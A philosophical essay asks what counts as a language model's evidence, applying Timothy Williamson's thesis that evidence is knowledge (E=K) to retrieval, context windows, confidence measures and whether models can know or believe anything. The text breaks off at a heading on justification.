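# Evidence as knowledge, and what counts as a language model's evidence

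## Evidence, knowledge and the parts of a language model

Philosophers use "evidence" to mean whatever affects what it is reasonable to believe, but they disagree about what it consists of. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in a 1997 article and in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a thinker's evidence is exactly what the thinker knows, a much-discussed thesis known as E=K. He had people in mind, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions on which people act. Researchers regularly judge how well these models respond to their evidence, and those judgements depend on what the evidence is.

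Take a small case. Someone asks a language model when the bridge in their town reopened. The true answer is 2019, and a text with that date was among those the developers used to train the model. Before the model answers, a search tool puts a web page in front of it, and the page gives the year as 2021. The page is wrong. The model might reply "2021", or "2019", or mention both dates. Whatever it replies, what was its evidence? There are at least four candidates:

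1. The evidence is the training text, the enormous body of writing from which the model learned, including the passage with the correct date.
2. The evidence is everything in the context window, which is all the text the model can process at the time: its instructions, the conversation so far, the web page and its own output.
3. The evidence is the retrieved page alone, since that is the item someone fetched in order to support an answer.
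4. The evidence is only the truths that the model has retained from training or taken in from the text in front of it.

These answers lead to different results in the bridge case. If the training text is the evidence, the model has a document with the right date, and the reply "2021" goes against it. If the page is the evidence, the evidence supports "2021". The whole window gives much the same result as the page, unless it also contains something that counts against the page, such as a remark by the user about driving across the bridge in 2020. On the fourth candidate, the result depends on whether the date survived training in a form the model can use. This candidate is also the closest to E=K, provided that a language model can know anything at all. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) raise that question in *Defining Knowledge* by asking whether GPT-4 truly "knows" the Earth is round.

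### How a language model arrives at an answer

Choosing among the candidates requires some knowledge of how a language model works. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number called its weight. The pattern of connections and the weights together determine the network's output for any input. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic operation is to take a string of tokens and compute a probability for each token that could come next.

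Training sets the weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the first stage, pretraining, in which the network works through a corpus of often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. At each point the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model is good at continuing text plausibly but bad at following instructions. In posttraining, developers train the model further on selected pairs of prompts and responses, then tune it towards the responses that human raters prefer. Both stages change the weights, so "the training text" strictly includes the selected prompts and responses as well as the pretraining corpus.

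Reading the sentence about the bridge in training moves the weights a little, as do a vast number of other sentences, but no step in the procedure stores the sentence itself. Sometimes the combined effect is that the model will later continue "The bridge reopened in" with "2019". Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*, a tutorial from the maker of the Claude models, describes such recall as a side effect of learning to predict text. Recall is patchier than the size of the corpus suggests. A model tends to be reliable about famous things and unreliable about obscure ones, such as a town bridge. A retained fact is a truth that a model can state from its weights alone, with nothing in the context supplying it. The model may not have retained the reopening date even if the training text contains it.

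When a user types a question, training is over and the weights stay fixed, but the context window changes. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the model's training data. The window includes the answer as the model writes it, because the model adds each new token to its input before generating the next. Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) gives the example "Who directed Fight Club?" The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one is picked at random according to those probabilities, perhaps "David". The program adds "David" to the question and feeds the longer string back in, and the next token may be "Fincher". So once a model has written "2021", "2021" is among its inputs. The model may not use everything in the window, and Anthropic's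 documentation says that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills up.

In retrieval, a program outside the model searches the web or a collection of documents and copies what it finds into the context window, next to the question. The network processes this text as tokens, like everything else in the context. People use retrieval on the assumption that the search results are more reliable than what the model would recall unaided, but this assumption can be badly wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a search engine that in May 2024 advised its users to add glue to pizza sauce, a recommendation that came from a joke in a forum thread.

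Their own experiments resemble the bridge case, but use extracts from a database of facts instead of web pages. They took questions that two models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, answered correctly with no context, and then supplied an extract containing a wrong answer. The Qwen model now gave the right answer 8.2% of the time and the Llama model 12.0%, although the prompt allowed both to use what they had learned in training. The Llama model gave a wrong answer in about a fifth of these cases, and in most of the others it did not give a definite answer. Having the right answer in the weights did little to bring it out when the context contained a wrong one.

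### Reading off a model's confidence

A test of how a model handles evidence usually needs to measure the model's confidence as well as record its answer. Philosophers call a thinker's degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. Someone who is 75% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.75 in rain. Keeling and Street describe three ways researchers assign credences to language models.

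The probabilities that the network computes for tokens are one source. In the bridge example, suppose the model splits "2019" into "20" and "19", gives "20" a probability of 0.9, and then gives "19" a probability of 0.4. The whole answer has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Because multiplying penalises long answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for *m* tokens is the *m*-th root of their product. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines confidence this way. Here the geometric mean is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6, so the method yields 0.36 or 0.6 depending on the convention. A variant is to give the model the claim, ask "True or false?", and use the probability of "True".

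A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is and take the percentage it states. Another is to ask the same question many times. The answers vary because tokens are sampled at random, and the share of repetitions that give a particular answer serves as the model's confidence in it. If 100 repetitions produce "2021" 55 times, "2019" 40 times and something else 5 times, the model's confidence in "2021" is 0.55 on this measure. Researchers also combine these methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) collects several answers to each question, finds the most common one, and averages the percentages that the model stated when it gave that answer.

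Different measurements of a language model's confidence may not converge on a single number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given to questions from four datasets and changed only the text before each answer when they read the token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. They also tested whether stated percentages or token probabilities were better calibrated, meaning closer to the share of answers that were right. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better-calibrated signal changed with the preceding text.

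Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models do, the available techniques may fail to track them. I may learn a good deal from a model's answer of "75%" without learning that anything in the model is 75% confident. "Credence", applied to a model, is therefore best taken as a name for whichever of these readings a researcher has used, leaving open what that reading reflects.

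### Evidence as what a thinker knows

Outside philosophy, evidence is often an object, such as a knife in a plastic bag or a letter in an archive. Philosophers have mostly understood it differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) describes how widely their views vary. Bertrand Russell thought of evidence as sense data, the immediate contents of present consciousness. W. V. Quine took it to be the stimulation of one's sensory receptors. For Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, it consists of one's current mental states. A prominent form of Bayesianism, the approach that models rational belief with probabilities, in effect identifies evidence with whatever one is psychologically certain of. Several of these views are hard to apply to a system that takes in only text, because it has no sensory receptors and whether it has mental states is disputed.

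Williamson's view differs first in requiring evidence to consist of propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. He argues in *E = K, but what about R?* that only a proposition can be inconsistent with a hypothesis or make it more probable. On this way of speaking, a bloody knife is not evidence, but the proposition that there is blood on the knife may be. He recommends asking which propositions an account of evidence counts as evidence.

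The question is awkward for the first three candidates in the bridge example, since a corpus, a window and a web page are all bodies of text. To turn a page into evidence, one has to choose a proposition that goes with it. That could be the proposition that the bridge reopened in 2021, or the more cautious proposition that, according to the page, the bridge reopened in 2021. The cautious one is a fallback proposition, a weaker claim about the text that can be true even when the text is wrong. In this example, only the fallback proposition is true.

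On Williamson's account, evidence is knowledge (E=K), and only truths can be known, so only truths can be evidence. People can be sure of a falsehood, and have excellent reasons for believing it, but they can't know it. If the bridge reopened in 2019, then no one knows that it reopened in 2021, however many web pages give that date, so that proposition is not part of anyone's evidence. Someone who reads one of those pages may still know what is written on it.

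The thesis is about a person's total evidence, which is everything that belongs to their evidence at a given time. What it is reasonable for them to believe depends on all of it. In an example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, you tell me that your name is Fritz, and I am justified in believing it until I learn something that suggests you are a pathological liar. I still have your testimony, but combined with the rest of my evidence it no longer supports the belief. Williamson identifies total evidence with "the totality of truths you know". He still defends this view in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence* (2023), against the charge that it conflicts with Bayesian reasoning. *Evidence and Inference* derives the same equation of evidence with knowledge from the idea that evidence is what allows us to make inferences that extend our knowledge.

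Nobody seems to have published an application of E=K to language models, so any claim about what it implies for them is an inference from Williamson's view. He has not endorsed such an inference.

### What a verdict on a model presupposes

Suppose the model reads the page and still answers "2019" just as confidently. A researcher who counts the page as the evidence will conclude that the model ignored it. But if the model had retained the true date, and retaining it amounts to knowing it, then under E=K the date was already part of the model's evidence. The answer fits that evidence, unless reading the page made the model lose that knowledge. If the model had instead retained nothing and produced "2019" by luck, the same answer would deserve a much worse assessment.

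Published verdicts depend on this too. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, test whether models raise and lower their confidence as Bayesian principles require. In one condition, they take passages that support the correct answer to a question, rewrite them to contradict the originals, and treat the results as evidence that should lower the model's confidence. Only GPT-4o, when asked to state its confidence, behaved as they expected. By E=K, the false contents of such a passage are not evidence for anyone. The fact that the passage contains those sentences can be evidence, but how far it should lower a model's confidence depends on how often such passages are accurate.

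Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, conclude, by contrast, that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them that another model had given a particular answer and how accurate that model was. They compared the responses with those of an ideal observer who takes the stated accuracy at face value. But the other model did not exist, and the experimenters made up both its advice and its accuracy. Any claim about what it answered was false, so the models being tested could not know it. They could know that the prompt contained such a claim, and an ideal observer who started from that evidence might update by a different amount.

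Whether a model's evidence is the information in its context or what it knows matters even when nothing in the context is false. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of coin tosses, either as a record of every toss or as a count of heads. For an ideal observer the two are the same evidence, so new tosses should shift its estimate equally in both cases. Across nine models, however, a record of 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new observations, while a summary of 64 carried as much as 9 to 151. If evidence is the information in the text, the models treated equal evidence unequally. It is less clear that the evidence was equal if evidence is what the model knows, because a reader can know the result of each of 64 tosses without knowing how many were heads.

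## The argument that evidence is exactly what one knows

Williamson's case for E=K starts from the work that evidence does in reasoning and asks what could do that work. The argument has five steps:

1. Evidence has three tasks. It rules out hypotheses, it is what the best hypothesis explains, and it is what the probability of a hypothesis is conditional on.
2. Only propositions can perform these tasks.
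3. Only true propositions can perform them properly.
4. A truth belongs to a thinker's evidence only if the thinker has access to it, and the access that matters is knowledge.
5. Any truth that the thinker knows can perform the tasks, however the thinker came to know it.

Steps 1 to 4 lead to the claim that all evidence is knowledge, and step 5 adds that all knowledge is evidence. A philosopher can accept one of these claims and deny the other, and several objections to E=K challenge only one of them.

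### What evidence does

Evidence rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence*, the fact that a suspect was in Cleveland during a murder in Columbus rules out the hypothesis that the suspect committed the murder. Evidence is also what people try to explain. A doctor may conclude that a patient has a cold because a cold would best explain why the patient's throat tickles. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Evidence also makes hypotheses more or less probable. The probability of a hypothesis conditional on some evidence is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability that the evidence holds.

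Williamson's claim that only propositions can perform these tasks covers explanation too. On his view, a cold explains why someone has a tickle, and "that someone has a tickle" is a proposition, whereas the sensation is not. The *Internet Encyclopedia* questions this, because when Newton explained the tides, he seems to have explained something that happens in the sea, which is not a proposition. Some theories of probability also assign probabilities to types of event, such as a coin's landing heads, according to how often they occur. The encyclopedia replies on Williamson's behalf that his argument concerns reasoning, and people can reason only from something they grasp about the tide, such as that the water rises twice a day.

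Even so, the answer depends on how we choose to use the word "evidence". Williamson thinks that a theory may tidy up the term for its own purposes, and that it should be judged by whether it explains more, and more simply, than its competitors. So the fact that people call a bloody knife evidence does not refute him, and he can't refute a rival just by citing his definition.

### Why evidence has to be true

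Suppose that "the bridge reopened in 2021" could be evidence even though the bridge reopened in 2019. Someone who rejected every hypothesis that conflicted with this evidence would reject the truth. Ruling out a hypothesis should show that it is false, which only true evidence can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if evidence consists of known propositions, no body of evidence rules out any truth. Evidence that consisted of a person's beliefs or certainties could rule out truths. A Holocaust denier may be quite certain of his claims, but Williamson thinks it plainly wrong to credit him with evidence that rules out the Holocaust.

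If evidence could be false, pieces of it could also contradict each other. Suppose one web page gives 2020 as the year of reopening and another gives 2021. If the contents of both count as evidence, the total evidence has probability zero, and calculating a probability conditional on it would require dividing by zero. This problem does not arise for E=K, because whatever is known is true and truths never contradict each other.

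Williamson answers some apparent counterexamples by separating a claim from its approximate version. A walker may rely on a signpost that gives the distance to the next village as 5 km when it is 5.1 km. The exact claim is false, so it is not evidence, but the walker can know that the village is about 5 km away, which is enough for planning the walk. He also allows that true evidence can mislead. If someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, the truths about where the police found fingerprints and what the witnesses said can make her guilt highly probable.

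The argument that evidence must be true is most convincing for ruling out hypotheses. It is less convincing for explanation and probability, since a detective can ask what would best explain a witness's story, or how probable the story makes someone's guilt, even when the story is a lie. Williamson claims only that these tasks would be "more problematic" if evidence could be false. He can say that the detective needs to explain the fact that the witness told the story, which is true. If evidence must be true, a person under a perfect illusion has less evidence than she thinks, a consequence many philosophers resist.

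### Why justified true belief is not enough

Truths that nobody has discovered are not part of anyone's evidence, so a truth must stand in some relation to a thinker to count as that thinker's evidence. Belief alone seems too weak, because a lucky guess is not evidence. Justified true belief, meaning belief in a truth for good reasons, is a more plausible candidate.

Williamson argues against this proposal in *Knowledge and Its Limits* with a case about balls drawn from a bag, each put back before the next draw. He watches a film of the completed series, and every ball he has seen so far was red. Before seeing the next draw, he reasons that it was probably red too. His belief that it was red is true and he has good reason for it, but he does not know that it was red.

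He then compares two false hypotheses. On one, the draws he has seen were red and the next was black. On the other, the first draw was black and the rest, including the one he has not seen, were red. His evidence rules out that the first draw was black, since he saw that it was red, but not that the next was black. If justified true belief were enough for evidence, his evidence would rule out both. The natural explanation of the difference is that he knows the colour of the first ball but not of the next.

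He adds that counting justified true beliefs as evidence would set off a chain reaction. Suppose the viewer has seen 18 draws, all red, and began by regarding every possible share of red balls in the bag as equally likely. The probability that draw 19 was red is then 19/20, or 95%. If 95% is enough to justify belief and draw 19 was in fact red, it would count as evidence just like the draws he has seen, and the probability that draw 20 was red would rise to 20/21. If draw 20 was also red, it would count too, and so on. If the next 19 draws were all red, he could therefore add them all to his evidence without watching any more of the film, even though the 18 draws he saw make it only 50% probable that they were all red.

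Someone might object that he lacks observation, not knowledge, since he saw the first ball but not the next. Williamson replies that observing something adds it to one's evidence only by letting one know it. If someone sees a draw and then completely forgets it, it is no longer part of their evidence.

The bag example shows that evidence requires more than justified true belief, but not that it requires knowledge, since a critic could propose some other condition stronger than justified true belief. Williamson chooses knowledge partly because it needs no added conditions. *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson 2022) traces this preference to his early work on telling things apart. To tell two rods apart by length is to come to know that their lengths differ. If rational belief were sufficient, a person with a faulty ruler who rationally concluded that two equal rods differed in length would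 have told them apart, which is absurd, because there was no difference to detect. Requiring the rational belief to be true would rule out this example, but Williamson regards a condition that theorists add by hand as a sign that the theory is in trouble. Knowledge avoids this problem because it already includes truth.

Comesaña and Kantin objected in 2010 that E=K conflicts with Gettier cases, which made philosophers doubt that justified true belief is knowledge. Edmund Gettier described two such cases in 1963. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has always owned one in the past and has just offered Smith a lift in one. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or a friend is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where the friend is. In fact Jones is driving a hired car, and the friend happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true, and most philosophers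 think he is justified in believing it, but he doesn't know it. Comesaña and Kantin argue that E=K makes it hard to explain how he is justified. He inferred his conclusion from the claim that Jones owns a Ford, which is false, so under E=K it isn't part of his evidence and can't justify anything.

A defender of E=K can reply that Smith has good evidence for his conclusion even though he inferred it from a false claim. Smith knows what Jones used to drive and that Jones offered him a lift in a Ford. These facts make it probable that Jones owns a Ford, and the either-or conclusion is at least as probable because it is true whenever Jones owns a Ford.

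This answers the original case, but only if Smith still knows the facts about Jones. If he has forgotten them and keeps only the belief that Jones owns a Ford, he has nothing left that could support the conclusion in the same way. A language model could easily be in this position if training left it with a false claim and none of the truths that once made the claim plausible. Williamson would probably not be troubled. In *Knowledge First* (2014), he holds that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge, and he grades other beliefs by how probable they are on what the person knows. On this usage, Smith's belief was never fully justified, although it may have been highly probable. Anyone sure that Smith's belief is justified in a fuller sense has a reason to reject the account.

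### Why everything known counts

Someone could accept everything so far and still hold that only some knowledge is evidence, perhaps what people perceive or find by looking inward. Williamson rejects such restrictions because of the way people use evidence in history and science. The evidence that the Holocaust took place consists of publicly available historical facts, which people learn from documents, testimony and the work of historians. An account that limited a person's evidence to facts about her present perceptions would exclude most of it.

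He makes the same point about physics. The evidence for a theory is normally on public record, open to anyone with the training to follow it, and is not about what goes on in physicists' minds. A particular physicist's belief in a theory may make the theory more probable, but only given a further assumption about how reliable physicists' beliefs are. The argument is persuasive about what people cite as evidence, but a critic can still say that the historical facts are conclusions, which people cite because everyone already accepts them, and that the real evidence is whatever supports those conclusions.

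Jeffrey Dunn (2014) argued that letting inferred conclusions count as evidence leads to a contradiction. Williamson sets out the argument with one of Dunn's examples. When I wake up and see light coming through the curtains, I infer that the sun has risen. Call the fact about the light E and the conclusion A. E makes A probable but does not guarantee it, since someone might have put a lamp outside the window. Suppose the probability of A given E was 0.9. By conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, the probability of A becomes 0.9 once I learn E. But if I come to know A by this inference and all knowledge is evidence, A becomes part of my evidence and its probability is 1, which contradicts the value of 0.9.

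Williamson replies that the two numbers belong to different times. Inference takes time, especially for someone who has just woken up. Using Dunn's own figures, he distinguishes three stages:

| Stage | What the person knows | Probability of E | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the light | Neither E nor A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After seeing the light | E | 1 | 0.9 |
| After concluding that the sun has risen | E and A | 1 | 1 |

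The contradiction disappears, because each probability reflects what the person knows at that stage. Dunn had considered a similar reply and rejected it. He found the move from 0.9 to 1 mysterious, since E had already raised the probability of A as far as it could and no other information had come in from outside.

Williamson answers that one can gain knowledge without receiving new information at that moment. He gives the example of seeing a woman who looks vaguely familiar and realising some minutes after leaving that she was John's sister. He then knows that John's sister was there. People have many such abilities to recognise things, and these can produce knowledge that a person could not have worked out in advance by calculating probabilities. Knowledge of A also depends on more than E. If white smoke rises from the Sistine Chapel, I can come to know that the cardinals have elected a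 new pope. If a disgruntled Swiss Guard had let off the smoke during the voting, I would have believed the same thing without knowing it. The two cases differ in whether circumstances were favourable, and the calculation that gave 0.9 did not include that.

This reply shows that E=K is consistent. It also shows that, if E=K is true, two people could see the same smoke and draw the same conclusion, but the conclusion would become evidence for only one of them, because of something neither can see. Dunn wanted the last step explained in terms of support. Williamson explains it in terms of success, and someone who thinks evidence should be all about support is likely to find this unsatisfying.

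Zardini (2017), in *K ⊈ E*, argues that not all knowledge is evidence, because people can gain knowledge by inferences that fall short of proof. Williamson gives a reason for denying that every justified true belief is evidence, and Zardini applies the same reason to knowledge. Suppose that a person's evidence allows her to infer something and thereby know it. Under E=K, the conclusion joins her evidence. The enlarged evidence may allow her to know something further, which joins it too. A long series of such small steps could greatly expand her evidence even though she has only drawn conclusions from what she already had. In the film, the viewer might see enough red balls to know that the next one was red, add that to his evidence, come to know that the one after it was red, and so on.

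One response is that the risk of error builds up, as it does in the preface paradox. An author has good reason to believe each sentence in her book, but also good reason to believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere, because it has so many sentences. Similarly, the viewer of the film might lose his claim to know as the series goes on. Zardini argues that this response is unlikely to stop his argument if one accepts closure, the principle that a person can extend her knowledge by deduction from what she already knows.

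Williamson's reply to Dunn suggests another response. Strong support for a true prediction does not guarantee knowledge, because circumstances must also be favourable. He accepts that someone can come to know that all the balls in an urn are red by sampling enough of them, but only if, for instance, she did not keep picking the same ball. So some inference in Zardini's series may fail to give knowledge, and the expansion would stop there. The defender of E=K then has to accept that there is a last draw the viewer knows to have been red, and that it may be almost impossible to say how it differs from the next. E=K does better here than the view that justified true belief is evidence, because it at least allows the series to end, though without an account of where.

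### Whether a proposition can be evidence for itself

If everything I know is part of my evidence, then each thing I know seems to be part of the evidence for itself. Jessica Brown made this a central objection in her book *Fallibilism* (2018). Fallibilists hold that a person can know something on the basis of evidence that leaves open the possibility that it is false, while infallibilists hold that the evidence must guarantee it. In 1988 one philosopher described the acceptance of fallibilism as "virtually universal", but McGlynn (2019), reviewing Brown's book, observes that this had changed thirty years later, partly because some philosophers had adopted a more generous conception of evidence. On E=K, which is one such conception, my evidence includes everything I know and so automatically guarantees all of it.

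Brown thinks the drawbacks of this are too great. Brown (2022), in *Replies to Fratantonio and Lasonen-Aarnio; Goldberg; Greco; Kelp, Carter and Simion; Littlejohn*, imagines asking a friend for her evidence that the government lifted coronavirus restrictions too early. It would be no answer for the friend to repeat that claim, even if she knew it was true. Brown argues that infallibilists have to treat such an answer as correct. Much of what people know comes from what others tell them, and being told something does not guarantee that it is true. If knowledge requires evidence that guarantees what is known, then either people do not know most of what they have learned from others, or what they know is itself part of their evidence for it.

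Williamson replies that any theory of evidence that uses the standard definition of support has the same result, not just E=K. On that definition, e is evidence for h if e raises the probability of h. If e is evidence for anything, its probability must have been less than 1 beforehand, because taking for granted what was already certain would not change any probabilities. The probability of e given e is 1, so e raises its own probability and is evidence for itself.

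He regards the consequence as harmless. People once resisted the idea that 0 is a number, and many find it odd that in logic an axiom has a one-line proof that consists of the axiom. He thinks that in both cases an extreme instance of a useful general rule looked like a mistake. Williamson (2022), in *Theorizing about evidence*, compares Brown's complaint to a possible objection to the standard account of validity, on which a valid argument never leads from truths to a falsehood. "It is raining, therefore it is raining" is valid on this account, and logicians do not revise the account just because no one would use that argument to persuade anybody.

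Brown agrees that the definition causes the trouble for everyone who uses it, and she concludes that philosophers should change or replace it. In her example, someone says that a vaccine's safety is evidence that the manufacturer's shares will rise, but is not evidence that the vaccine is safe, which seems a sensible thing to say. On her proposal, evidence for a claim must be able to give someone a justification for it that they lacked, or strengthen one they had. She accepts that formal theorists may use "evidence for" in a technical sense. But infallibilists often support their view by appealing to how people ordinarily talk about knowledge, and she doubts that they can then set ordinary talk aside when it goes against them.

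Brown seems to me to have the stronger argument about ordinary talk, but this matters less for E=K than it may appear. E=K says that what a person knows is part of that person's evidence. The further claim that it is evidence *for itself* also requires an account of support. Brown says explicitly that she directs her examples against the further claim, not against the claim that knowledge is evidence. Someone could accept E=K, adopt her narrower account of support, and give up the infallibilist view that whoever knows something has evidence for it that guarantees it. Williamson would not want to do this, since he uses the probabilistic definition of support throughout his theory. But the objection shows only that if a model knew the bridge's reopening date, repeating the date would be a poor answer to someone who asked for its evidence. It does not show that the date would not be part of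 the model's evidence.

### Two rival accounts

Some philosophers hold that a person's evidence is what that person knows without inference. In 1996 Patrick Maher defended a related view, on which evidence includes what people know by observation. Such an account can keep the requirements that evidence be propositional, true and known. It denies that all knowledge is evidence, because it counts inferred conclusions as knowledge but not as evidence. Dunn's puzzle and Zardini's series do not arise for it, because a conclusion never joins the evidence from which someone drew it.

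The restriction does not help with self-support, as Brown notes, because by the standard definition a proposition that someone simply observes is still evidence for itself if it is evidence for anything. The restriction also requires a clear line between inferring something and knowing it without inference. Some cases are hard to place on either side, such as realising on the way home that a half-familiar woman was John's sister, or remembering a date long after forgetting how one learned it. Defenders of the restriction must also explain why historians cite as evidence facts that they worked out from other facts. They can say that "evidence" in such contexts is a loose term for conclusions beyond reasonable dispute. That view is possible, but it gives up the ordinary practice that led Williamson to reject restrictions.

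The other rival view identifies evidence with experiences, such as the visual experience of seeing something yellow. *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* attributes to Conee and Feldman, among others, a version in which experiences work much like premises in an argument. Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew defend a similar view in their published debate with Williamson. They say that experience, including rational insight, is the basic evidence that makes everything else evident.

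An argument for this view is that justification has to end somewhere. If I believe one proposition because of another, I need a justification for believing the second too, and I can't keep adding propositions forever. My belief that my back hurts seems to rest on the pain itself. It makes sense to ask for evidence for a belief, but not for a pain. So, the argument goes, justification ends with experiences.

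The account rejects Williamson's claim that evidence must consist of propositions, at least if experiences are not propositions. Some of its supporters reply that an experience can represent the world as being a certain way, and so can have true or false content. But the content of an illusion is false, so these supporters would instead have to reject Williamson's claim that evidence must be true. Either way, the account's supporters deny that something is evidence only if the thinker knows it. On their view, a pain can justify a belief simply because the person feels it.

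Williamson agrees that justification ends somewhere, but he thinks it ends in knowledge. If I see that it is raining, I know that it is, and this knowledge need not rest on further evidence. He allows that experience may be necessary for gaining some evidence, but he denies that the experience is the evidence.

He also thinks people have a bad reason for identifying evidence with experiences. They assume that if someone can't tell two situations apart, she must have the same justification in both, since it would be unfair to blame her for a difference she can't detect. But imagine a long series of situations in which she can't tell each one from the next, although the first and last are plainly different. If the assumption were true, she would have the same justification in each situation as in the next, and so the same justification in the first as in the last, which is false. A supporter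 of the view can avoid this result by requiring the experiences to be exactly the same, not merely indistinguishable to her, but then the argument about unfair blame no longer explains why experiences should be special.

Williamson's final objection is that experiences are hard to fit into a theory of probability, because one can't calculate the probability of a hypothesis conditional on a pain. Someone who counts experiences as evidence could instead use the proposition that one is having that pain, but Williamson thinks this turns the account into a crude version of his own, in which people always know exactly what their evidence includes. Dougherty and Rysiew may not mind, because they are not trying to build a theory of probability. Their main reason for putting experience first is that seeing a red mug and seeing a perfect hologram of one are alike from the inside, and that anyone finding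 out what the world is like has to start from this shared appearance. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a compromise, in which a person's evidence includes both what she knows and what she experiences.

### Which steps apply to thinkers other than people

The three tasks are not specific to humans. A chess program that rules out a move, or a medical system that estimates the probability of a disease, needs some input that is true or false, and false inputs can lead it to rule out truths. So the arguments that evidence must be propositional and true apply to anything that reasons. But they assume that the reasoner grasps the propositions in some sense, because the reply to the objection about the tides relied on this. A program can calculate with a proposition that a programmer has assigned to one of its numbers without grasping the proposition at all.

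The claim that access means knowledge relies more heavily on judgments about people. Readers judge that the man watching the film does not know the colour of the next ball because they are used to the difference between seeing something and predicting it. They have no equally familiar way to judge a language model. A model that retained the bridge's reopening date and one that guessed it correctly would give the same answer. To apply Williamson's distinction, someone would need a way to tell retention from a good guess, perhaps by asking related questions or varying the wording.

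Treating all knowledge as evidence works fairly well for thinkers other than humans, since it does not require eyes or inner experience. Someone can learn about the Holocaust entirely from texts. The rival accounts are harder to extend. If evidence comes from experience, it is an open question whether a language model has any. If evidence is limited to what one knows without inference, we have to decide whether a date that training left in the weights is more like something the model observed or something it worked out, and neither comparison is obviously right.

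Williamson's replies to his critics assume more about the thinker. His answer to Dunn depends on a moment when the thinker accepts a conclusion outright, rather than merely having evidence that makes it probable. It also relies on abilities to recognise things, which he says embodied creatures need to find their way about. He does not require sophistication. He says that young children and other animals act on what they know about their surroundings, even if they can't think about their own evidence. But he explains their knowledge by saying that animals need it to survive and have cognitive systems that produce it, and he holds that whoever knows something believes it. A language model doesn't need knowledge to survive as an animal does, and whether it believes anything is disputed.

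## Whether a language model can have evidence at all

If a thinker's evidence is exactly what the thinker knows, then a language model has evidence if and only if it knows something. A model that knows nothing would have no evidence even with the web page that gives 2021 as the year the bridge reopened in front of it. Even the weaker claim that the page gives that year would not be part of its evidence, because the model would have to know that too.

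There are two main arguments that language models know nothing. The first is that knowing something involves believing it, and language models have no beliefs. The second is that knowing something involves being justified in believing it, and a system without senses or consciousness can't be justified in believing anything. Under E=K, either argument would be enough to show that a model has no evidence, so anyone who wants to credit it with evidence has to find a mistake in both.

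### Whether models believe anything

Williamson holds that whoever knows something believes it, so the argument about whether models have beliefs matters to his account. People who deny that they do usually point to how models work. A model produces the words "the bridge reopened in 2019" by calculating which tokens are likely, so the words seem not to express a view about the bridge. In 2026 Millière and Buckner found the field still split between people who credit models with human-like capacities and people who see shallow pattern matching.

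Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that language models have beliefs, desires and knowledge. They object to the word "just" in the claim that a model is just a system for predicting text. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic might add that text prediction explains everything a model does, which would leave nothing for beliefs to explain. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody knows how to show this, for language models or for human brains.

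Their positive argument starts from what people see models do. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers it. They think the obvious explanation for its success at answering questions is that it knows a lot, and they leave it to the sceptic to show otherwise. They also suggest that a model might come to have beliefs through training, which inclines it to say certain things. On this view, the model believes something because it is inclined to say it. When a person finds a claim natural to say, we usually suppose that an earlier belief explains why, but they think a model may not need any such earlier state.

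This seems too generous as it stands. A model will write that the moon is made of cheese if asked for a fairy tale. Its inclinations also shift with small changes in the surrounding text, as Kim and Kang found when they measured its confidence. Cappelen and Dever would reply that children and irrational adults are erratic too, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. That is a good answer to someone who thinks models have no beliefs at all, but it does not settle whether a model that says "2021" on some repetitions and "2019" on others believes either date. That question matters for E=K because evidence consists of particular propositions.

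A more demanding account would count a claim as a model's belief only if the model makes it consistently, however the question is worded, and uses it in further reasoning. On that account, a model might believe that Paris is the capital of France but have no belief about a town bridge. Cappelen and Dever give an example of a model using a claim in reasoning. In their conversation with ChatGPT, a bag holds 1,000 marbles, of which 999 are red and large and one is blue and small, and the user draws one at random. ChatGPT put its confidence that the marble was red at 99.9%. When the user added that the marble was small, it lowered the figure to 0%. One conversation about a textbook puzzle proves little about beliefs in general, but the new information changed the answer as a new belief would.

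Another response is to deny that knowledge requires belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man who insists that he knows no English history and then gives several correct dates for English monarchs. The man thinks he is guessing, but he once learned the dates and has forgotten learning them. Radford concluded that he knows the dates without believing them. Williamson can't accept this conclusion, but E=K doesn't depend on his view that knowledge requires belief. A defender of E=K could follow Radford and say that a model can know a date it learned from text and reliably produces, whether or not "belief" is the right word for its state. The defender would still have to explain how such a model differs from a printed encyclopaedia, which has no knowledge of the many truths it contains.

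### Whether models can be justified

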